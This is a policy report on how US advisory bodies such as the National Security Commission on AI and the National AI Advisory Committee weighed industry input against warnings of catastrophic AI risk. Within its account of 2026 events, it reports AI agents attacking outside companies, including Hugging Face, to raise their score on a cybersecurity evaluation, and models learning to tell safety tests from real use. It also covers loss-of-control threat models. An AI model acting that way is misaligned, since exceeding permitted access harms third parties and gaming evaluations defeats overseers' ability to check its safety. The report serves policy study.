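# How national advisory commissions on AI weigh industry testimony against expert warnings of catastrophic risk

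## What national AI advisory bodies do and what they are asked to weigh

National advisory bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) are commissions, councils, committees, task forces and individually appointed advisers that recommend policy to a government but cannot make it. The United States, France, Britain and Canada have all used them since 2018. Governments turn to them for expertise from outside the civil service. On AI, much of that expertise is in the companies that build the systems, invest in them or sell the chips they run on, so the people best placed to inform a government often have a financial stake in its decision. Many scientists, including some at those companies, warn that advanced AI could cause mass deaths or escape human control, neither of which has happened yet.

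### Kinds of body, and how advice travels

Advisory committees are easiest to count in the United States, which keeps a public database of its federal ones. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide for Congress, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) counted 1,021 committees in fiscal year 2023, on subjects from grain inspection to childhood vaccines. Statutes required 58% of these committees and presidential directives only 3%. The median committee had 16 members in 2020.

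Governments have taken advice on AI from four kinds of source. A law creates a statutory commission and sets its task and usually its lifespan; Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence this way in 2018. A standing committee advises year after year while its members come and go. Some standing committees are also statutory, such as the US National AI Advisory Committee, which must by law report to the President and Congress at least once every three years. A council of company chiefs is made up of the heads of large firms, who bring knowledge and can also commit their companies to action. A single adviser is someone a minister or president trusts, who works without colleagues who might dissent and often without minutes.

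Advisory bodies usually follow the same process. A government or legislature writes a remit and someone picks the members, who then meet, question witnesses, read written submissions and draft a report. In the United States, the head of the sponsoring agency has the final say on membership unless a statute or the President has given that power to someone else, and no law prescribes how to find candidates. A federal official must also call each committee meeting, approve its agenda and attend, so the government controls the schedule even when the members are outsiders.

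Officials and legislators decide whether to turn an advisory body's recommendation into a law, order, budget or programme (uptake, for short). As Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain, the US President must tell Congress what he will do about a *presidential* committee's public report, or why he will do nothing. This requirement does not apply to committees that Congress or an agency set up.

### Balance, openness and the gaps in both

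The main American safeguard is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, or FACA. Senators feared that, without public scrutiny, advisory committees could exert "subjective influence not in the public interest" on officials. The act requires committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", to open their meetings and to let the public inspect their papers. An agency must normally announce a meeting 15 days ahead. Anyone may send the committee a written statement, but the agency's guidelines determine whether they may also speak.

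The balance rule is weaker than it sounds. An agency that chooses to set up a committee must file a plan showing how it will find a cross-section of qualified and affected people. Committees required by a statute or the President don't need such a plan. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that Congress or the President deals with balance in these cases while drafting the founding text. If that text asks for AI experts but doesn't mention their employers, a committee full of company staff may satisfy it.

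Openness has larger gaps. FACA does not apply to:

- bodies made up entirely of federal employees, or bodies that the executive branch does not manage or control;
- groups that meet only to give individual advice or exchange facts;
- subcommittees that report to a parent committee and not directly to an official;
- gatherings at which members do research or draft position papers for later discussion.

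Congress can also exempt a committee from the act entirely. If the law creating a committee does not specify whether the act applies, the agency head or a court decides, as a court did for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The act does not cover a single adviser because it governs only committees.

Committees under the act can still close their meetings, for instance to protect trade secrets, and this has long been ordinary practice. FAS's *Advisory Committee Meetings Often Closed, and More from CRS* (2015) reports 825 committees, 68,179 members and 7,173 meetings in fiscal year 2014. In 2020 Congress's audit office found that some committees had not complied with the rules on minutes.

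### What happens when an adviser has a stake

FACA covers the committee as a whole. Individual members are subject to separate ethics rules, which depend on how the appointing official classifies each member.

Most of the rules apply to special government employees, who do temporary work for the government, paid or unpaid, for at most 130 days in any 365-day period and often keep an outside job. Congress created the category in 1962 because the government could not get the experts it needed if they had to give up their private careers, according to the guidance page *Special Government Employees*. Those on a committee must use their own best judgement on the government's behalf and file a financial disclosure with the agency.

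An official can instead appoint the same person as a "representative" of an industry, a union or some other group. Representatives are not government employees. The government expects them to argue for their side, and agencies do not review them for conflicts of interest. A cloud company's vice president could therefore be subject to disclosure rules on one committee but not on another.

The main rule for employees, including special government employees, is that they must recuse themselves from decisions in which they have an interest. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, describes the underlying criminal statute as a ban on taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that will have a direct and predictable effect on the employee's financial interests. A recommendation about AI policy in general may not count as a "particular matter", since it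 may not single out any company.

Officials can also waive the rule. *5 C.F.R. Subpart C* sets out two tests. An ordinary waiver requires a finding that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the person's integrity in the job, and testimony to good character does not count. Members of FACA committees can get a waiver on easier terms. The official only has to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, and may consider how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without a stake. This is not hard to justify in a field where most leading specialists work for a few firms or own shares in them. Both kinds of waiver must be issued in writing before the person acts. The public can request a copy, but the agency may redact parts of it.

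People move between government posts and the companies those posts deal with, a pattern known as the revolving door. A cooling-off period is a set time during which a former official may not lobby or take certain jobs. The main federal restriction on senior officials bars them from lobbying their old department for a year, but they can still join a company. Under *18 USC 207*, this restriction does not apply to special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their final year, and the ethics office can waive it for others. Many part-time advisers will never serve long enough for it to apply.

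### The warnings in their own terms

Warnings about AI range from lost jobs to human extinction. This report focuses on warnings of catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths or the failure of critical systems. Such harm could result from misuse, for example if someone uses an AI system to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. It could also result from loss of control, when a system pursues something its operators did not ask for and they cannot stop it. Existential risk is narrower and more extreme, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

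Existential risk became a mainstream political subject on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement must have been easier to sign because it named no mechanism and proposed no policy, but those omissions also limited its use to advisory bodies.

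The expert assessments of 2026 are far more specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and many others, 2026), the broadest of them, grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley in England. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the 100 or so experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. According to a summary by the sustainable-development institute IISD, the report covers malicious use, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks; malfunctions, including possible loss of control; and wider effects on society, such as disruption to work.

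In the briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi (2026) highlights three of the report's findings that bear directly on catastrophe: 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse, AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, and models were learning to tell a safety test from real use. The last finding is a problem for any government that plans to rely on testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The law blog Inside Privacy points out that Bengio and colleagues made no specific policy recommendations, which leaves others to decide what policies should follow from the evidence.

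The report came out in February, before an incident that summer alarmed people inside the industry. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. One target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development", as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

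In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but worried about a group of agents that was just as badly behaved and more capable. Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei also argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to understand it. The attack did happen, but the six-to-twelve-month figure is one chief executive's judgement, and an advisory body would want to know what it is based on.

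### Why some people doubt them

Much of the doubt is about forecasting. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. He accepted that safety concerns were legitimate but called the public warnings unscientific (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). In a conference talk, he supported his view by listing earlier alarms that had come to nothing, including the prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years and the belief that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release (龙, 2026, *黄仁勋发声*, in Chinese).

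A poor forecasting record should lower confidence in precise dates. It is weaker evidence against warnings of catastrophe, because a wrong guess about radiologists' jobs has little bearing on whether someone could misuse a biological design tool.

Huang also argues that self-improving AI is a collection of sensible engineering techniques, such as learning from feedback and generating training data, and that a company can contain the risk by evaluating and testing its product before release. This is a reasonable description of ordinary software practice, but the attack on Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, so a check before release would have come too late.

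Independent experts are also unsure how fast the danger will grow. The international report found that leading systems can excel at difficult tasks and still fail at simpler ones. It described progress up to 2030 as uncertain, though it projected continued improvement. Someone can accept all of these findings and still think a takeover of the internet is a long way off.

Other critics accept some of the danger but object to the remedy. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued the weekend Amodei's essay appeared that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei partly agrees, conceding that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead. He also thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because that year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

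### Company chiefs on both sides

Opinion on the risk does not divide neatly between an industry that plays it down and experts who play it up. The 2023 signatures already contradicted that division, and events in 2026 have shown that it no longer holds.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists among the signatories Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Meta's chief scientist, whose company's leaders had stayed away three years earlier. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that in early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

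The chiefs followed on September 12. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

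None of them asked for a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay that also welcomed a White House accord on the subject, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He instead proposed legislation that included compulsory risk assessments and speed limits on AI that builds better AI.

Huang rejected the warnings within the week and suggested that the people issuing them had ulterior motives. He argued that the companies wanted relief from laws that already applied to them. Yet only weeks earlier, he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that a refusal would expose the warnings as a bid for regulatory capture, in which public policy serves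 the regulated industry instead of the public.

Each side can point out that the other has a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips, and a slower race could mean fewer sales. Anthropic's interest is less obvious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, then observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may have less to lose from limits on the pace of development than its competitors do. These interests don't show that either chief executive is insincere or wrong, but they do mean that a witness's employer is a poor guide to what the witness will say about catastrophe, and that a company's warning needs the same checking as a company's reassurance.

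Governments also have their own positions on AI, so an adviser's warning could be received very differently depending on which official reads it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by July the heads of the leading AI companies had roughly agreed that outsiders should test their systems, while the Trump administration championed deregulation in public but admitted in private that a hands-off approach could not last. In September President Trump dismissed talk of an AI takeover as a "hoax". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes a Republican and a Democratic senator pressing at the same time for a federal programme to assess AI systems, arguing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough".

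### Five questions and a rule for counting

The bodies differ so much in size, powers and secrecy that comparison needs a fixed set of questions:

1. Who sat on the body, and who chose them?
2. Whom did the members hear, in public or in private?
3. What did members and witnesses say about catastrophic risk, if anything?
4. What became of the advice?
5. Where did the advisers go next?

"Industry" can cover almost anyone in the field, so this report defines industry members and independent experts narrowly, and many people are neither. An industry member is a member whose main job when appointed was at a company that develops, sells or invests in AI, or that supplies AI companies with chips or cloud computing. An independent expert is an adviser or witness who had no job or financial stake in an AI company at the time.

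In an invented committee of three, the first member is a vice president at a cloud computing company and counts as industry. The second is a professor of computer science who owns shares in an AI start-up. Her main job is at a university, so she does not count as industry, but her shares mean she is not an independent expert either, and her stake should be listed beside her name wherever it is known. The third runs a consumer charity, owns no shares and joins an AI company a year after the committee reports. He was an independent expert when he served, so his later move falls under the fifth question and does not change the count.

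Counted by main job, the committee therefore has one industry member out of three, although two of the three had a financial interest in AI while serving and all three eventually had a tie to the industry. A count by main job will often understate industry ties in this way, but a person's job at appointment is usually on the public record, whereas shareholdings often are not. The count also measures only employment, so on a real committee Amodei and Huang would each count as one industry member, whatever their views on risk.

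## The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a defence act that became law on August 13, 2018. It told the 15 commissioners to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for the country's security and defence, and listed nine subjects to review. As described in the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, most of these concerned competitiveness, research, workforce and data. One was ethics, and another was the risk of using AI in war, which according to The Cipher Brief included "escalation dynamics", or how a conflict gets out of hand. This gave the commissioners a reason to study one route to catastrophe, but their main job was to work out how the United States could advance AI.

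The commission's $10 million in funding came out of the Pentagon's budget. Congress first set it to end in October 2020 and then gave it another year.

### Who sat, and who chose them

The leaders of six congressional committees picked 12 of the commissioners, with Republicans and Democrats choosing six each. The Pentagon picked two and the Commerce Department one. Inside Defense traced the appointments through congressional records.

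| Commissioner | Appointed by | Job or former post when appointed | Industry member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services | Former chief executive of Google | No |
| Robert Work (vice chair) | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services | Former deputy defence secretary | No |
| Safra Catz | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence | Chief executive, Oracle | Yes |
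| Steve Chien | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence | AI group supervisor, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | No |
| Mignon Clyburn | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce | Former communications regulator | No |
| Chris Darby | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence | Head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund | No |
| Ken Ford | Bill Nelson (D), Senate Commerce | Head of a Florida research institute | No |
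| José-Marie Griffiths | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce | President, Dakota State University | No |
| Eric Horvitz | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Yes |
| Andy Jassy | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Yes |
| Gilman Louie | Commerce Department | Partner in a venture capital firm | Yes |
| William Mark | Pentagon | Division head, SRI International | No |
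| Jason Matheny | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence | Former head of an intelligence research agency | No |
| Katharina McFarland | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services | Former assistant defence secretary | No |
| Andrew Moore | Pentagon | Dean at Carnegie Mellon, then head of Google Cloud AI | From January 2019 |

Four commissioners were from industry when they were appointed, counting Louie as a technology investor. Moore was a dean when the Pentagon named him in November 2018, but he had moved to Google by the commission's first meeting in March 2019. Five of the 15 commissioners at that meeting were therefore from industry.

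The count leaves out two people with obvious industry ties. Darby's fund invested in technology companies, but it did so for the intelligence agencies. Schmidt had left the top job at Google and already chaired another Pentagon advisory board, so his main occupation is hard to classify, though he certainly had investments in AI. Including both would bring the total to seven, just under half.

Both parties and the Trump administration chose executives. Catz and Jassy joined while their companies were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud computing programme.

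### The lawsuit over secrecy

The commission worked in private for its first year. Between March 2019 and January 2020 it held five full meetings, all unannounced, and took more than 100 briefings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the Pentagon for records in February 2019 and the commission itself in September, and sued 16 days after the second request.

The case concerned two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release existing documents on request, while the openness rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) apply without one. The government's lawyers argued that neither law applied to the commission, and they had to change their reasoning halfway through.

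The commission first argued that it was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act because it only gave advice. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument on December 3, 2019, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Congress had called the commission an "establishment in the executive branch", one of the phrases the law uses to define an agency. In the same defence act, Congress had expressly exempted a different commission, on cyberspace, which showed that it knew how to grant an exemption.

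The lawyers then argued that because the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. They added that FACA exempts any committee made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, and that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees. McFadden rejected both arguments on June 1, 2020. In this second opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) held that the commissioners were temporary employees because the commission was temporary, and that they worked only intermittently: "All the members have day jobs". McFadden dismissed EPIC's separate claims under administrative law but ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its records.

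By its own count, the commission held five public sessions lasting about 15 hours, released more than 2,500 pages in response to information requests and posted over 700 pages of drafts for comment. The preface to its report describes this as a commitment to transparency. When EPIC (2021) announced a settlement that July, it said the rulings had forced the commission to be open. The sequence of events supports EPIC's account, since the government fought disclosure under both laws and lost.

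The documents gave a partial view of how the commission worked. They included an email exchange, with the names blacked out, about a footnote that sharply criticised Europe's data protection law. An internal paper called the consequences of China's AI use "draconian" but described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for the technology. In an email that EPIC (2021) obtained, Schmidt suggested points for a commission text, including a national disaster plan in case America lost its overseas chip supply. One would expect such advice from a former technology executive, and nothing in it points to a private interest.

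Openness also came late. When McFadden made the second ruling, the commission had already delivered its initial report and its first interim report.

### Whom the commissioners heard

Commissioners and staff took part in "hundreds of discussions" with academics, entrepreneurs, ethicists, diplomats and soldiers, according to the preface. It gives no breakdown, so it doesn't show how much time went to companies and how much to their critics. McFadden wrote in his second opinion that the 100-odd early briefings came from government agencies and members of Congress. Departments also lent the commission civilian and military staff, according to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*.

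NSCAI's *Staff List* names about 60 outside contributors but not their employers. They included prominent scholars of military AI such as Paul Scharre, Heather Roff and Michael Horowitz. The commission therefore had access to people who knew the case against autonomous weapons well. It also heard from enthusiasts. One outside presenter recommended AI tools for screening job applicants and told commissioners that cutting hiring time mattered as much as making good decisions.

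The commission went only part of the way toward what one critic, EPIC, sought in its submission. The group asked for binding legal limits on the use of AI and warned that the commission could not "simply kick the can down the road". The commission recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor, stronger powers for the federal privacy board and a task force to consider legal restrictions, but proposed no limits for Congress to enact.

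### What the final report said about catastrophe

The commissioners unanimously approved the final report on March 1, 2021, as Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) records. The report ran to 756 pages. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* mainly emphasized its message that the government needed to put AI to use quickly.

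The contents page of NSCAI's *The Final Report* gives a rough measure of its priorities. Eight of the 16 chapters form a part called "Winning the Technology Competition", which is largely about staying ahead of China. Chapter 4 covers autonomous weapons and the risk of escalation, but no chapter is devoted to people losing control of advanced AI. The commission also wrote "blueprints", detailed plans for carrying out its advice, for every chapter except chapter 4. That omission fits the same pattern, but it may mean little because chapter 4 spells out its own recommendations.

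In a short passage of its January 2021 draft, NSCAI wrote that AI with broad, human-like abilities would have an enormous economic, social and security impact, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". It said the United States "should not shy away from" working towards such systems. The passage contained no warning that they might be hard to control. A little over two years later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction risk from AI.

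The published version of that section, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, keeps the heading on more general AI and still stresses how far AI was from human abilities. To describe the state of the technology, it quotes a 2019 article in which Moore, by then head of Google Cloud AI, wrote that the question was no longer how AI works "but what it can do for you". This is a small example of a commissioner's commercial optimism going directly into the commission's description of AI.

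The commissioners took catastrophe more seriously when it involved weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* describes how a war could escalate without anyone intending it. A system might fail, or two opposing systems might interact in ways nobody had tested. Either side might then misread what had happened, and because AI speeds up the fighting, commanders would have less time to de-escalate. This is a form of losing control, but the commissioners attributed the danger to machines that malfunction or move too fast and did not suggest that machines might pursue aims of their own.

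The commission's main remedy was for the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. It also recommended talks with both countries on crisis stability and common testing standards with allies, along with research into arms control verification and ways to stop autonomous weapons spreading.

They opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons for three reasons:

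- After years of UN talks, countries still had no agreed definition of these weapons.
- No country could check another's compliance without seeing the code inside its weapons, which no military would allow.
- Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mainly constrain countries that keep their word.

The second reason is the strongest, and the commission left room for narrower rules once verification became possible. The third is a prediction about rivals' behaviour. The commissioners also judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure that American weapons were safe and lawful, and that a human who approves an attack remains accountable even if the machine completes the later steps alone.

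Critics thought this was complacent. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the commission's confidence with the view of human rights and arms control specialists that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. An article in Just Security argued that the commission should have looked harder at the danger to civilians from weapons that select their own targets, because the person who launches one does not choose the specific target. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected to the report's overall framing as a contest with China.

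The evidence that the industry members were responsible for these priorities is weak. Congress had asked for a plan to advance AI, and opposition to a ban was already US policy, as the commissioners pointed out. A panel of generals and professors with the same instructions might well have reached the same conclusions. The vote was unanimous, so the ten commissioners from outside industry also accepted these priorities.

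### How the advice reached the law

The commission sent Congress recommendations in interim reports and quarterly memos before publishing its final report in March 2021. In that report's preface, it said Congress had adopted "a number of" them in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 and the executive branch had taken up others. The preface gives no figure for either and names no executive order, so the commission's success rate cannot be calculated from it. EPIC, a critic of the commission, agreed that many of its recommendations affected legislation almost immediately, citing the commission's own claims of success on Twitter.

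It is easier to trace how the commission influenced law and policy than how much it did. The armed services committees of the House and Senate write the annual defence act, and the four people who led them in 2018 had each appointed a commissioner. Congress named the 2021 act after one of them, Mac Thornberry, who had chosen Schmidt. The commission's staff worked closely with members of Congress and their aides, and it supplied draft laws and executive orders so that officials could act quickly. It planned to spend its last months pressing for its recommendations to be implemented.

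The extension of the commission's own mandate is one change that can be traced from request to statute. Schmidt's emails, released to EPIC (2020), include one from April 2019 about a request for the extension. The defence act passed that December gave the commission an extra year.

The commission's largest requests were for money. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners called $40 billion for AI research a "modest down payment" and envisaged federal spending eventually reaching hundreds of billions. Whatever the merits of the case for that spending, companies like those of the five industry members stood to gain from much of it.

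### Investments, complaints and replies

Most of the complaints concerned Schmidt. CNBC (2022) found that he made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while chairing the commission, including one in Beacon, a freight logistics company. One critic told CNBC that this was "absolutely a conflict of interest". CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law, and noted that Congress had designed the commission as an outside group of industry participants.

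Schmidt disclosed his finances to the government on a 38-page form. EPIC learned of the form through its lawsuit, but the government withheld every page, so outsiders cannot check what he owned at the time or compare it with what he worked on. A later disclosure, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) published when he testified there, lists him as a director, officer or adviser of companies including SandboxAQ and Rebellion Defense, both of which work on AI. That disclosure dates from two years after the final report and does not show what he held as chair.

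The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, complained that Schmidt had warned Washington about China's AI industry while pursuing personal and business connections with it. Schmidt's organisations declined to comment or did not respond. Hillhouse, an investment firm that manages a fund in which Schmidt invested, told Quartz that the fund's portfolio contained no Chinese AI companies. Asked about the period when he invested, its spokesperson at first gave no answer, then said the fund had never held "any pure AI companies". That wording would not rule out large technology firms that work on AI among other things.

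The complaints about the other executives are based on their employers' business with the government. Oracle and Amazon wanted Pentagon cloud contracts while their executives helped write advice on how the Pentagon should adopt AI. EPIC obtained emails from Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore, and alleges no misconduct in its summaries of them.

The only breach of law a court established was the commission's failure to open its meetings and records as FACA requires. The conflicts of interest remain matters of appearance. Since the recusal rule may not cover general advice on AI policy, Schmidt could have had a large stake in the commission's advice without breaking any rule.

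The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt, Work and the executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that EPIC calls a "privatized version" of the commission. According to Fortune (2025), Schmidt chairs the project and is its main funder, and the project hosts an AI exhibition in Washington for companies and officials. A post on the project's blog attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" and "virtue signaling". Because the project is a private organisation, it can advise the government without having to open its meetings to the public under FACA.

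## The US National AI Advisory Committee and its statement on existential risk

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) as a standing committee to advise the President and a White House office. It was part of the same defence act that put some of the security commission's advice into law. The committee first met in May 2022, under the openness rules that the security commission had resisted. In October 2023, five months after scientists and company chiefs had called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, the committee published a two-sentence statement on existential risk. It asked that the subject not distract from others.

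### Who sat, and what Congress asked of them

Members of the public nominated candidates, and the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed the committee's first 27 members for three-year terms, renewable once. Twelve came from industry. Ten worked for Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia, Anthropic, Salesforce, Workday, SAS and DataRobot, and two for Parity and Credo AI, small firms that help other companies check their AI systems. Seven were academics. The other eight came from non-profits, a union federation's technology institute and BSA, a software trade association. Counting BSA's chief executive as industry would bring the industry total to 13.

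Twelve of the committee's 27 early members (44%) came from industry, compared with a third on the security commission. The others included Ylli Bajraktari, the security commission's former executive director. By May 2024 the committee had shrunk to 23 members, 11 of them from industry.

The committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, ran the non-profit EqualAI. In a panel discussion transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *The Future of AI* (2023), she explained that members served in their individual capacity. A Microsoft executive on the committee therefore did not formally represent Microsoft.

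The committee's charter, reproduced on the website of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), lists 13 duties. The first is to advise on American competitiveness. The third covers the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that can match or outdo people at a very wide range of tasks. Members must also advise on whether the government's AI programme deals adequately with safety and security. No duty mentions catastrophic risk, but the duty to follow progress towards artificial general intelligence gives the committee good reason to consider what could go wrong if someone built it.

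### Whom the members heard

CAIDP, an advocacy group, complained in October 2022 that the committee had not posted the public comments or meeting records required by the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The committee posted the four comments for that month's meeting after CAIDP wrote to it. CAIDP also asked why the government had hired a contractor to draft the committee's reports, and noted that at one open meeting members answered none of the more than 20 questions from the public.

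The committee received no more than four written comments for any meeting between October 2022 and October 2023, according to *NAIAC Public Comments*, a list kept by NIST, the standards agency that handles the committee's administration.

Committee members heard a wider range of views from invited guests. NAIAC's web page, *National AI Advisory Committee*, lists briefings they held in June 2023 with civil rights organisations, disability advocates, unions, copyright groups and associations of under-represented people in AI. BSA and the AFL-CIO union federation, which were among the guests, each already had an official on the committee. None of the organisations existed mainly to study catastrophic risk.

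Existential risk came up on August 3, at a hearing of the committee's working group on AI's future. NIST lists two written comments for the hearing, one from Francesca Rossi of IBM and one from Yoshua Bengio, a signatory of the extinction statement. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) ordered the risks by how soon they might arrive. He described bias and discrimination as already well established, and wrote that misuse could threaten elections and national security within one to three years. He added that loss of control, with existential risk, might follow "in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty".

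Bengio referred members to his Senate testimony from a week earlier for the full argument. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told senators that he and the two researchers who shared his Turing Award had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level competence, which people had once thought was decades or even centuries away.

Bengio asked the committee to support fast, adaptable regulation and much more safety research, but he put talks with China first. He expected other countries to join more easily once the United States and China agreed on standards for monitoring AI. He also wanted non-profit laboratories in several democracies to do classified research on defences against "rogue AIs", partly so that the work would survive if democracy weakened in one of them.

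### The Center for AI Policy's submission

The only written comment listed for the committee's October 19 meeting came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk and separate from CAIDP. Its executive director, Thomas Larsen, sent the comment the day before. Larsen (2023) saw a significant chance that AI would seriously threaten national security within three to ten years.

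His argument started from the computing power used to train advanced systems, which had been growing about 4.2-fold a year. Large training runs cost $100 million, and some projects were already planning $1 billion runs. AI was also starting to automate parts of AI research, which would speed up progress and attract more investment, so capabilities might increase sharply within months. Systems smarter than people could then escape control or be used as weapons.

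Larsen conceded that past forecasts had erred in both directions. He concluded only that it was unwise to be highly confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away. His requests were far bolder:

- a registry of advanced AI chips, showing where they are, who owns them and what they are for;
- a federal office that would license companies before they developed or deployed a new frontier model;
- power for that office to pause dangerous projects in a clear national security emergency;
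- international agreement not to develop smarter-than-human AI until adequate safety techniques exist, with chip export controls against countries that refuse.

A modest claim about timing can support strong measures if the possible harm is large enough, as with insurance. But Larsen did not quantify the "significant chance" or estimate what licensing would cost, and members would have needed some idea of both to weigh his proposals.

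He also argued that voluntary standards were too weak because companies profit from building larger systems even when the risks are severe. His example was the model scaling policy of Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark was on the committee. The Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) linked its requests to the committee's duty on artificial general intelligence, so it was asking members to do something Congress had already assigned them.

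### Two sentences, author unknown

The National AI Advisory Committee's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023) states that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society". The statement cites no evidence and recommends no action.

The statement gives no names, vote or day of the month, so it is unclear who drafted it, how the committee adopted it and whether anyone dissented. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023), the official notice of the October 19 meeting, gives the meeting's main purpose as reporting working-group findings, identifying recommendations and hearing from a subcommittee on policing. Minutes might answer these questions, but NIST leaves them out of its archive of the committee's papers and invites people to request them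 by email.

The committee recorded votes by name on at least some occasions. NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) for February 22 show how each member voted on proposals about police use of AI. Ashley Llorens of Microsoft recused himself from a vote on disclosing common commercial products, and Ayanna Howard, a university dean, recused herself from a vote on sensitive police uses. The minutes give no reason for either recusal.

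The committee classed the statement as "non-decisional", a label it also gave to a working group's paper that October, *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach*. In that paper, Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2023) said their views were not those of the full committee. The statement on existential risk has no such disclaimer, and a later summary of the committee's work (NAIAC, 2024) lists it as one of two "Committee Statements". It seems to have been the committee's shared position, though not a formal recommendation.

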